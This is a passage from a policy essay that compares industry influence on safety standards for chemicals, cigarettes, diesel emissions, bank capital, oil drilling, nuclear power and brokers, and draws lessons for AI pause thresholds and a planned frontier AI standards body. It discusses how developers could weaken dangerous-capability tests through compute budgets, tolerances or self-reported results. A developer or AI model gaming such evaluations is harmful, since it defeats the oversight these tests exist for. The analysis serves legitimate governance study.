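Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked the limits against the human studies that the committee itself had cited. They collected groups of workers or volunteers for whom a study gave both the exposure and the number of people affected. Their main statistic is r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

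| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
| Exposure (as a multiple of the limit) against share of people affected, r² | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Limit against exposure found in the studies, r² | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |

In the 1976 data, people exposed to twice the limit did not suffer more often than people exposed to half of it, though they should have if the limits reflected health alone. The limits corresponded much better to the concentrations the studies had found, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average reported exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had chosen levels it thought industry could achieve.

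The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Factories tend to keep very poisonous substances at very low concentrations, so limits and exposures would rise and fall together across chemicals even if the committee had considered only health. For the 1986 edition, Roach and Rappaport also included only groups exposed at or below the limit, which by itself brings limits and exposures closer together. The overall share of people affected also depends on a few large groups. Half of the people affected in the 1986 data came from a single group exposed to quartz dust, and excluding that group lowers the share from 14% to about 9%.

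Their side-by-side comparison is more convincing. For 28 substances in the 1976 edition, it gives the committee's reason for each limit and what the cited studies had reported at exposures below that limit. In 21 cases, the studies had found adverse effects at those lower exposures. For example, the committee set its limit for chlorine dioxide at 0.1 ppm to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, although one of its references described slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that. Many of the other effects were milder, such as sore eyes or throats among volunteers.

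The committee's reasons for doing this are partly conjecture, as Roach and Rappaport admit. Stokinger had praised "realistic" limits based on industrial experience because they avoided "wasteful over-engineering", and the committee had acknowledged in the 1940s that it balanced health against cost. Striking that balance is a legitimate choice for somebody to make, but the official definition mentioned only health, so employers and workers reading the list couldn't tell how much protection the committee had given up to limit costs.

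The companies' role later became even harder to trace. Castleman (1994), in *ACGIH*, reported that the newest edition of the committee's justifications no longer cited the unpublished company material.

#### What carries over to a pause threshold

The committee's dependence on companies has a close parallel in AI. Developers hold most of the results on dangerous capabilities, and a standards committee without laboratories or computing power would have to rely on their summaries. A developer could influence the cut-off without a vote if its employee drafted the technical justification.

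A cut-off based on existing practice could also drift upward in AI, whereas limits on chemicals have mostly come down as industry got cleaner and evidence of harm accumulated. AI models become more capable with every generation. If a committee set the cut-off a little above what current models can do, because that seemed realistic, it would have a reason to raise the cut-off at each revision. Suppose the best current models raise novices' success at a laboratory task 2.6-fold, as in the invented trial, and the committee settles on threefold. If models reached fourfold two years later with no disaster so far, fivefold would look like the realistic figure.

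The parallel with AI does not extend to the evidence available for detecting a bad limit. Roach and Rappaport could count thousands of exposed people, and a few workers' deaths were enough to show that the vinyl chloride limit was too high. If an AI threshold for help with biological weapons is too high, the error may go unnoticed for years, until it leads to a disaster too serious to treat as a data point.

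### Cigarettes: a test that smokes differently from people

EU law limits the smoke of one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Manufacturers measure these with a machine that smokes the cigarette under an ISO procedure. A second procedure, the intense method, comes from Canada. An Australian study, *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, used both procedures and gives their settings.

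| | ISO method | Intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of each puff | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes in the filter | Open | Blocked |

The machine draws 35 ml a minute under the ISO method and 110 ml under the intense one. Holes in the filter let in air that dilutes the smoke before it reaches the machine, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them. So a manufacturer that adds holes can lower the official reading much more than it lowers the amount a smoker inhales.

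RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 cigarette brands with the intense method. The readings were at least twice the manufacturers' declared values for every brand, and more than 20 times for some. DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018) reports that Marlboro Prime had the largest gap, with 26 times the tar on its label, and that all but one of the 100 brands exceeded the legal limits. RIVM later measured all the filter cigarettes on sale in the Netherlands. Its *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports readings up to 15 times higher than under the ISO method, with every brand over the limits for tar and carbon monoxide.

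Not every brand necessarily broke the rule as the legislators meant it. The legislators chose 10 mg knowing that manufacturers would use the ISO method, and might have picked a higher number for a harsher test. If every brand had measured 2.6 times as high under the intense method, a limit 2.6 times as high would have had the same effect. But the ratio varied widely between brands. RIVM (2023) lists Chesterfield Red with 10 mg of tar on the label and 26.5 mg under the intense method. A brand with 1 mg on its label and Marlboro Prime's ratio of 26 would reach 26 mg, almost the same level. The second cigarette would look ten times safer under the ISO method, and changing the limit could not correct that.

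#### How the test came from the industry

The ISO committee on tobacco took its methods from CORESTA, a research association that cigarette companies dominate. In a 1993 letter that became public through litigation in the United States, a Philip Morris researcher wrote that the industry controlled 100% of CORESTA and put its share of the ISO committee at about 80%. He wrote that the best approach was to do all the technical work in CORESTA "and then have it endorsed by ISO". The committee's chairman had worked for Imperial Tobacco, and the industry credited him with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

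The companies disputed the head count after the journal *Tobacco Control* published an analysis of these documents in 2001. Richard Baker of British American Tobacco replied the following year in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*. He objected that the critics had relied on a few "highly selective quotations" and put the tobacco companies' share of the committee at 44%. Shatenstein points out in *Smoke in the machine*, a commentary in *Tobacco Control*, that nearly all the other members came from the industry's partners and suppliers. The same dispute arose over the consultants on Europe's AI standards committee.

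A 1993 internal memo from Philip Morris gives the best measurement in this case, because it separates the effect of changing the test from the effect of changing the product. The European Community had decided to limit tar to 15 mg, which Philip Morris had expected since 1988. The company's European branch led a three-year effort to harmonise the world's testing procedures, and the resulting ISO method lowered readings by about 1 mg at the 16 mg level. The Marlboro sold in Europe had measured about 15.5 mg, above the limit, and it measured about 14.5 mg under the new method. The executive who wrote the memo added that "no product change ever took place".

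A change of about 6% in the reading was therefore enough to bring the cigarette under the limit. Developers can change the result of an AI test by far more than that, for instance by adjusting only the computing budget.

Rivalry between the companies did expose one flaw in the standard tar test. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay as having 1 mg of tar. Smokers' lips partly closed the air channels in its filter, and with the channels blocked the reading was 5 mg. Philip Morris, whose own cigarettes had ordinary ventilation holes, protested that the test didn't suit Barclay's design. British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes deliver more to smokers than to test machines.

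The two companies fought over this at ISO meetings for several years. In 1989 they agreed to have CORESTA develop a new test for channel filters without changing how conventional cigarettes were measured, and Philip Morris agreed to end its litigation over Barclay. Philip Morris had exposed the flaw that hurt its sales but left in place the one that also applied to its own cigarettes. AI developers checking one another's models could likewise be expected to catch a competitor's unusual trick more readily than a lenient practice they all use.

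In the companies' defence, nobody designed the smoking machine to protect health. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a very similar method in 1967 to rank cigarettes under identical conditions, not to measure what a person inhales. The EU's legislators then attached health limits to the smoking-machine test because they had no other international standard. A pause threshold could go wrong in the same way, without any scheming by developers, if legislators borrowed a test that evaluators had built to compare models with one another.

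#### What the EU's court decided

In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking and 14 other organisations asked the national consumer-product authority to enforce the limits. The authority refused, and the case went twice to the EU's Court of Justice. The court's *Filter cigarettes* (2022) summarises the first ruling, which upheld the ISO method as valid and binding on manufacturers. The method did not bind the public generally, because the EU had never published it in its Official Journal.

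That seemed to give the campaigners a way to challenge the test, and a court in Rotterdam accepted their argument that the method was inadequate. The second ruling, on 21 April 2026, largely ruled out such a challenge. *EU Court rules cigarette emissions tests must be freely accessible to all* (Baldari, 2026) explains that anyone who wants to check compliance must have free and effective access to the ISO standards, at the EU's expense. But if the standards are accessible, nobody can use another method to get cigarettes taken off the market. According to *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (TabakNee, 2026), an article on an anti-smoking website, the foundation had read the standards in the Dutch standards institute's library and so was bound by them. The case has gone back to a Dutch tribunal. TabakNee expects little from that and thinks only a revision of the EU directive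 will change the test.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment. The judgment helps outsiders because they can no longer be told to pay for the text of a test they want to check. But it also shows how strongly a named test can protect a product, since RIVM, a government institute, measured the cigarettes itself and its results still couldn't get them withdrawn.

An outside evaluator could end up in the same position with an AI model. Suppose a law said that developers must halt if a model reaches a certain score "as measured by" a named standard, and the standard set a small computing budget for the test. An evaluator who got the model to that score with ten times the budget could publish the result but not trigger the halt. The EU's AI Act is less rigid than the tobacco directive on this point, because a harmonised standard creates only a presumption of conformity.

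RIVM could also buy cigarettes in a shop and test them in its own smoking machine, an advantage that AI evaluators often lack. Evaluators can't buy a model that is still in training, and even after its release they usually get it with its safeguards on.

### Diesel cars: a tolerance that doubled the limit

Inspectors usually allow for error before they punish anyone, and the size of that allowance can matter as much as the limit. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that some cigarettes exceeded the tar limit by almost 30%, even under the lenient ISO method. The Dutch authority fined nobody, and a spokesman said it allows a margin of 20% for tar and nicotine and 25% for carbon monoxide. A 20% margin raises the effective tar limit from 10 mg to 12 mg, which a cigarette with almost 13 mg still exceeds.

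The EU wrote a much bigger allowance for diesel cars into a regulation. Under the Euro 6 rules, a diesel car may emit up to 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. At first, carmakers had to show that they met this limit only in a laboratory, and many cars emitted several times as much on the road. The Commission was already preparing a road test with portable instruments when it emerged in September 2015 that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it.

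The 80 mg limit stayed in the law, but the new road test came with a "conformity factor" by which a car could exceed it:

- From September 2017, new models could emit 2.1 times the limit on the road, or 168 mg.
- From January 2020, the factor for new models fell to 1.5, or 120 mg.

There were two official reasons for the extra 88 mg in the first stage. Portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory, and the regulation set that uncertainty at 0.5 of the limit, or 40 mg. The other 48 mg was added only to give carmakers time to adapt their vehicles.

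National governments set these numbers in a technical committee in October 2015, about a month after the scandal broke. Carmakers had no vote. The Commission had reportedly proposed a first-stage factor of 1.6, which would have allowed 128 mg per kilometre. Carmakers wanted a higher factor than they got, and governments of countries with large car industries argued for leniency. On those figures, the final factor allowed about 40 mg per kilometre more than the Commission's proposal, a difference equal to half the legal limit. In February 2016 a motion to veto the result failed in the European Parliament by 323 votes to 317.

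Whether this weakened the rule depends on the baseline. The factor let cars emit up to 168 mg, more than double the 80 mg in the law, but that was still substantially less than diesel cars had been emitting on the road, and the Commission defended it as an improvement. Someone could therefore choose a baseline to support or deny a claim of industry influence.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the regulation because it made it harder for them to keep polluting cars out. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed with them. It held that the Commission had no power to use a technical measure to change a limit that the Parliament and the national governments had set in legislation. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment because the cities weren't directly affected and so couldn't bring the case. It didn't decide whether the factor was lawful. By then the 2.1 stage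 had ended for new cars. The Commission later reduced the allowance for measurement error as the instruments improved, to 0.43 and then to 0.1, which brings the road limit down to 88 mg.

An AI standard could easily include the same kind of allowance, and outsiders would find it hard to notice. If a law required a halt when a model raised novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and the test protocol allowed a factor of 2.1 for uncertainty, the working limit would be 21 points. The model in the invented trial, which raised the rate by 16 points, would pass. The EU's code of practice for AI requires the opposite, a safety margin that makes the company's limit stricter. A later standard could reverse that with a clause about measurement error.

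Developers would also have a better scientific excuse for a wide tolerance than the carmakers did. A portable exhaust analyser has an error of tens of per cent. In the invented trial, the confidence interval for the 16-point rise ran from 1 to 31 points, and a tolerance that covered that much uncertainty would allow almost any result. The car rule at least separated the two reasons for its allowance and gave the larger one an end date. A similar rule for AI would state how much of the tolerance covers measurement error and how much simply gives developers extra time.

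The EU could tolerate a phase-in period because the harm was gradual. Each year of excess emissions damaged people's health, and researchers could estimate the damage from air monitoring and medical records. A transition period that allows dangerous models to exceed a pause threshold would be harder to justify if a single model could cause a catastrophe.

### Banks: measuring one's own risk

The fourth case concerns who takes the measurement. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, money from its shareholders that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international minimums. Its earlier rules based the requirement on broad categories of loan. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models if their national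 supervisor approved the models.

One of the numbers a bank supplies is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. For a typical company loan of €100, the Basel II formula requires about €7.40 of capital if that probability is 1% and about €9.20 if it is 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the real probability is 2% therefore needs about a fifth less capital for the loan.

#### Predicted and actual defaults

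*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) tested whether German banks did this. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages from 2007, so a bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed categories in the same year. This helps to rule out the innocent explanation that the financial crisis raised defaults on all loans.

The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans that banks made under their own models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the fixed categories, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans. Behn and colleagues infer that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it, since a bank that believed the loans were safer would have had little reason to charge more.

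Comparisons of AI companies' policies lack this kind of evidence about motive. A supervisor learns more by comparing what a firm reports with how it behaves when its own money is at stake. Hervey Elkins had similarly compared the limits chemical companies recommended with the ones in their plants. A supervisor might compare the risk an AI developer reports for a model with the restrictions it puts on its own staff's use of that model, though a careful company could have other reasons for those restrictions.

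#### How much lobbying had to do with it

Researchers disagree about how Basel II came to favour large banks. Lall blames lobbying in *From failure to failure* (2012). He argues that big international banks reached the Basel Committee early, when its agenda was still open, and that other groups later found the main decisions hard to reverse. Young examined the same lobbying in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012) and found that it had less influence than people usually claim. The banks had extensive access to the committee, but regulators often rejected their requests.

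The two findings can both be true, because a committee can reject most of an industry's requests and still grant one that outweighs the rest, and permission to use internal models was worth a great deal. Young's work is still a useful warning against treating access as proof of influence. Someone who had only counted meetings between banks and the committee would have overestimated how often the banks won. The same caution applies to the workshops that AI developers had with the drafters of the EU's code.

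Behn and colleagues' result doesn't depend on who is right about the lobbying. Even if supervisors had devised the model-based approach on their own, each bank would have gained by reporting low risks once the rule was in force. Likewise, an AI developer that lost every argument in a standards committee could still influence when a pause is triggered, as long as it runs the tests and reports the results.

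#### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Under this "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement is based, may not fall below 72.5% of the figure calculated with the standard categories. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard categories and €50 billion under its own models. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it would need €4 billion of capital without the floor and €5.8 billion with it, because the floor raises its risk-weighted assets to €72.5 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

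The floor doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular bank cheated. But a bank whose loans really are unusually safe has to hold capital as if they were riskier, which weakens its incentive to lend carefully.

A similar floor for AI would limit how far a developer's own test could lower the measured danger below the result of a fixed outside test. If the outside test found a rise of 16 percentage points in novices' success and the developer's trial found a rise of 6, a floor of 72.5% of the outside result would set the official figure at 11.6 points, above a limit of 10. The developer could still argue that its own trial was better, but that argument could not bring the official figure below 11.6.

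Bank supervisors already had a crude alternative, the categories they had used for years. They could also soon compare a forecast default rate of 1% with the actual rate, because thousands of loans come due every year. Nobody has comparable categories for AI models, and a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe can't be checked against past catastrophes. People would need some other reason to trust the outside test, such as evidence that it predicts how much a model helps with harmless laboratory work that researchers can watch people do.

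## Industry-run standards bodies in oil, nuclear power and finance: what inquiries found

Outside tests can limit how far a frontier AI developer's own results count, but the organisation that writes and runs those tests may be one the developers set up themselves. Oil companies, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have had such organisations for decades, and official inquiries have examined how strict they were. The inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill is the most useful because it criticised the oil industry's standard-setter and recommended the nuclear industry's as a model.

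### Oil: a standard-setter that lobbies

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama appointed the Oil Spill Commission, which reported in January 2011. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, examines the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. API is the industry's main lobbyist in Washington and also writes technical standards that companies use around the world. The Department of the Interior, which regulated offshore drilling, had adopted many of these standards as federal regulations.

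The commission concluded that lobbying had compromised API as a setter of safety standards. API regularly opposed rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because the rules might also make it more expensive. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards had suffered as a result. One said the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet, and no longer reflected the industry's best practice. Because the regulator relied on API's standards, its regulations were weak too. At the time of the blowout there were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well, and none on the pressure test that shows whether oil or gas is leaking into it.

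These officials were criticising their own trade association, so their testimony deserves some weight. But the commission doesn't name them or describe a stricter draft that lost to a weaker one. API's lobbying is better documented. In 1993 API published a voluntary practice, RP 75, for managing safety and environmental risks offshore. When the regulator tried in the 2000s to make such management systems compulsory, API resisted for years. The government required them in October 2010, after the blowout, and incorporated API's text into the rule.

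The commission considered RP 75 a reasonable starting point. So API could write a usable safety standard, but it fought the obligation to follow one. Similarly, an association of AI developers might publish a sensible test while its members lobby against any law that makes the result binding.

API rejected the commission's criticism. Its upstream director, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" after reviewing a single incident (Van Ryan, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, API, 2011). But the commission had also listed 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which operators lost control of a well. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The dangers of drilling alone can't easily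 explain this gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from API's standards, because European regulators and working practices also differed.

Another reason the commission doubted API was that the association works by consensus. If nearly every member has to agree, the company with the most to change has the strongest reason to hold out. If five of six AI developers could keep criminals from stealing their models and the sixth could not, a standard that needed all six to agree would probably require less security than the other five already have, even if nobody lobbied.

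### The refinery fatigue standard

A separate investigation shows in more detail how API wrote a standard. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents but can't issue regulations, found that the operators were probably exhausted. Some had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. In March 2007 the board asked API and the United Steelworkers union to work together on a standard limiting working hours.

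The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013), an assessment by the board's staff, reports that early meetings typically had one to three union representatives, about 15 to 20 from industry and fewer than five other voting members. One of the others was a consultancy that API had hired to write the technical guide. On these figures, industry held about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the votes. The union walked out over the imbalance in August 2009. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (2009), API and the union each accused the other of undermining the work.

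API finished the standard without the union and published it in April 2010. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, approved it. API had advertised for participants in the Federal Register and contacted unions directly, which standards organisations usually consider open enough. The board's staff still thought the result was one-sided and found its limits looser than the science supported.

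| Limit in API's 2010 standard | What the board's staff compared it with |
|---|---|
| 7 consecutive 12-hour days in normal operation | Research linking more than 5 such days to fatigue and reduced safety |
| 14 consecutive 12-hour days during a shutdown for maintenance | A federal rule giving nuclear plant operators at least 3 days off in 15 |
| 19 consecutive 8-hour shifts during such a shutdown | API's own technical guide, which said this far exceeded standard scientific recommendations |

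A refinery that kept to the 14-day limit could not have made anyone work 29 days in a row, so even this version would have improved on the practice at Texas City. But it allowed the longest stretches of work around unit shutdowns and restarts, when many major accidents happen.

In its technical guide, API defended the lax limits on the grounds that companies would also have a system for managing fatigue, including checks on workload and staffing. But the standard mostly recommended the parts of this system ("should") rather than requiring them ("shall"), so a company could use the lax limits without the safeguards that justified them. A pause threshold could have the same flaw if it allowed more capable models on the assumption that developers had strong safeguards, but only recommended those safeguards.

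Britain's safety regulator understood the hours as triggers for a further risk assessment, not as limits on working time, and said that consistently working up to them would be unacceptable in Britain. The Frontier Model Forum's biological threshold has a similar purpose. Treating such a figure as a safe maximum gives much less protection than intended.

API published a second edition in 2019, which it said would further tighten the limits on consecutive hours and days, according to Insurance Journal (2019). This time the union took part, along with government and other groups. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) says the new edition changed several "should" statements to "shall" and made the riskiest exceptions harder to approve, though it also lists "increased flexibility" in the limits on hours. The board accepted the result in January 2021,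 nearly 14 years after asking for it, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. The second edition is some evidence that balanced membership produces a stricter text, although API had also faced years of criticism by then.

### The safety centre inside API

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission wanted the oil industry to set up a safety institute that would inspect companies' operations. It said the institute had to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because an advocacy organisation couldn't credibly police its own members. *Compromised API set for key safety role*, a January 2011 article by the campaign group Oil Change International, complained that the industry was pushing ahead with its plans for API despite the commission's warning. The Center for Offshore Safety opened that year as part of API.

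API keeps its standards work in a different division from its lobbying, but one person can still be involved in both. In testimony to a congressional committee, *Innovations in Safety Since the 2010 Macondo Incident* (2015), Hopkins introduced herself as a senior policy adviser at API whose job included "advocating for and advancing offshore safety". She had managed two of the four industry task forces that recommended changes after the spill, and she was extensively involved in developing API's standards. API may simply have sent Congress somebody who knew the subject, but she was also speaking for the industry to legislators who could have replaced the standards she helped write with law.

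The industry made progress even with the centre inside API. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that since the spill the industry had updated more than 250 API standards and practices and improved training and incident reporting. They judged that these and other changes, including a new federal safety agency, had reduced risk, though companies had not fully implemented them. The new agency and API's centre appeared at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

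### Nuclear power: strict reviews by other companies

The commission's model for a better body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its board consists mainly of utilities' chief executives, and its members fund it according to how many reactors they own. Industry holds a larger share of seats on INPO's board than on almost any committee that writes AI standards.

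Yet its reviews are demanding. When the commission reported, INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a 20-person team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, where it watched staff deal with simulated emergencies. It then wrote a report, and the plant had to say how it would address each problem.

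INPO grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out all the grades. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 indicates serious operational problems and leads to a shutdown, which makes it the closest thing to a pause threshold in these three industries. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

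Poor grades cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and charges lower premiums for sites with good grades. It also requires plants to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO. Federal law also makes the companies depend on each other, because every reactor owner must help pay the victims of a serious accident at any plant. The maximum payment in 2010 was more than $100 million per reactor, or over $10 billion across the 104 reactors then operating.

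Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this mutual dependence. He wrote that the utilities united against the threat from unsafe companies among them. Officials recalled that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident showed that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them.

But INPO has also needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met the company's managers without getting a satisfactory response. The plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to in March 1987, more than two years after the first warning. An industry panel that INPO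 had convened then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Nuclear plants have had fewer emergency shutdowns and exposed their workers to less radiation since the 1980s. INPO probably helped, but the NRC was regulating the same plants, and utilities also wanted to avoid losing money from unplanned shutdowns. The comparison with AI is limited because INPO could usually tell a utility that a safer plant would also run more reliably, whereas a pause threshold stops a developer from using a model that works.

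The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The damage had built up for years while INPO and the NRC were both inspecting the plant.

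Outsiders can't check how often INPO makes such mistakes, because it shows a plant's assessment only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, though the insurer can see the grades. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems. Secrecy helps staff to be frank with inspectors, but it could also let a lenient grade go unnoticed outside the industry.

### Finance: a private regulator under a public one

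The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Demis Hassabis took as his model for an AI standards body, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes.

FINRA gives the industry less control than INPO does. Its by-laws require more public members than industry members on the board, and reserve some of the industry's seats for small firms. It must file rule changes with the SEC, which can reject them and can also amend existing rules itself. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from members and ban people who refuse.

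The SEC has not always made full use of its power over FINRA. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its investigative agency, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA. In 2012 the GAO reported that the SEC had concentrated on FINRA's inspections and enforcement and given little or no attention to matters such as its governance and executive pay. The GAO also found that FINRA had no practice of reviewing its rules to see whether they had worked, and recommended that the SEC encourage such reviews. An AI agency with the power to reject a standard could similarly approve one and never check whether the tests in it still caught dangerous models.

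FINRA's worst known failure concerned Allen Stanford, a financier who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit worth billions of dollars until 2009. A special committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff failed to follow them up properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell within FINRA's authority. The SEC did no better, even though its inspector general found that staff in one office had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. As at Davis-Besse, having two overseers didn't help because both missed or neglected the same problem.

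Academics have also been able to evaluate FINRA in ordinary years, because it publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete customer complaints from these records. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob reported in 2021 that brokers who had complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the process was removing useful warnings. FINRA tightened the process in 2023 with the SEC's approval. Nobody outside the nuclear industry could do a similar study of INPO's grades.

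### What separates the strict bodies from the lax ones

The three bodies differ on four points that could explain how strict they are. The last column of the table shows the same four points for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| | API | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do members share the losses from one member's accident? | Yes, but the industry paid little attention before 2010 | Yes, through insurance, federal law and public opinion | Only a little | Partly, through public opinion |
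| Can a public regulator overrule it? | Yes, but the regulator relied on API's texts | Yes | Yes | No, under the current plan |
| Is it separate from lobbying? | No | Yes | Mostly | Undecided |
| Can it see members' data? | It had no inspections like INPO's | Yes, through plant visits | Yes, by legal power | Undecided |

Sharing losses wasn't enough to make the oil industry careful. After Macondo, the government suspended deepwater drilling for every company, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50%, according to early reports. The whole industry paid for BP's accident, as utilities had for Three Mile Island. But before 2010, oil companies had gone decades without a spill on that scale in American waters. Federal law also capped a company's liability for damages, excluding clean-up costs, at $75 million in most cases, while the spill cost tens of billions.

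In finance, firms share only small losses when one of them fails. An industry-funded scheme compensates a collapsed brokerage's customers up to a limit, and after the frauds and failures of 2008 the scheme raised its levy on member firms to 0.25% of their operating revenue. FINRA still investigates its members and bans brokers, which suggests that legal powers and a public supervisor can partly make up for weak common interests.

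Companies have policed themselves badly when the public regulator stepped back. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Oil Spill Commission therefore recommended that the oil industry police itself only as a supplement to government enforcement.

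Three bodies are too few to show which of the four points matters most. INPO has all of them and API lacked at least two, so comparing nuclear power with oil can't separate the effect of lobbying from that of inspections. The commission also studied INPO for lessons the oil industry could use, which is less probing than investigating it after a failure.

Inquiries follow disasters, so they reveal more about standards that failed than about ones that worked. Most of the hundreds of standards API has published may be good. A fairer method is to compare members of a scheme with non-members over ordinary years. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this in 2000 for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, whose use of peer pressure the commission described favourably. They found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly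 than non-members. The study measured pollution, not accidents, but it suggests that the focus on disasters isn't the only reason self-regulation looks weak.

### The four points in frontier AI

AI developers share some losses. This summer's safety failures at individual companies helped bring about the White House accord, which placed commitments on all six signatories. But there are no reports of a joint insurer or of any rule that would make one developer pay for another's accident. The developers also compete far more directly than the utilities did. Most American utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so they lost little by lending an engineer to a struggling plant. An AI company that helped a rival fix its safeguards would help it win customers and might reveal its own methods. It could also gain from a rival's accident if the public blamed the rival and not AI in general.

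Under the current plan, no public regulator could overrule the Standards Authority, whereas being subject to one is what most distinguishes FINRA from a trade association. President Trump said of the companies in September that "they're going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). That would be like having INPO's peer reviews without the NRC. A week earlier, 21 countries and the EU had issued a joint statement calling for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan, but such a statement gives nobody the power to reject a standard. The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU market regardless of what an American standards body decides.

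It is undecided whether the new body will be kept separate from lobbying. The functions reported so far don't include lobbying, and a new organisation could easily adopt a rule against it. But the founders all do their own lobbying, and Chris Lehane, the executive who confirmed the talks, runs OpenAI's government relations. Whether the body resembles INPO or API will depend partly on whether the companies' safety engineers or their policy staff sit on its committees.

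The Standards Authority's access to data is also undecided, because the September reports left open whether it would test models itself. Its planned incident-reporting rules would give it some information, but only after something had gone wrong. INPO learns about problems earlier because its inspectors go into the plants. If the Standards Authority only sets qualifications for auditors, their findings could go to the companies that hired them but not to the people who write the standard.

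## Ways to limit developer influence and the evidence for them

AI developers would still write the standard under the planned Standards Authority, even if it stayed independent of their lobbyists. Other proposals would take away developers' control over particular choices in a halt rule, such as who drafts the text, who judges a result, or what happens when the result is unclear. Most of these proposals have some evidence behind them, but a developer that loses control of one choice often keeps its influence over another.

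### Public drafting

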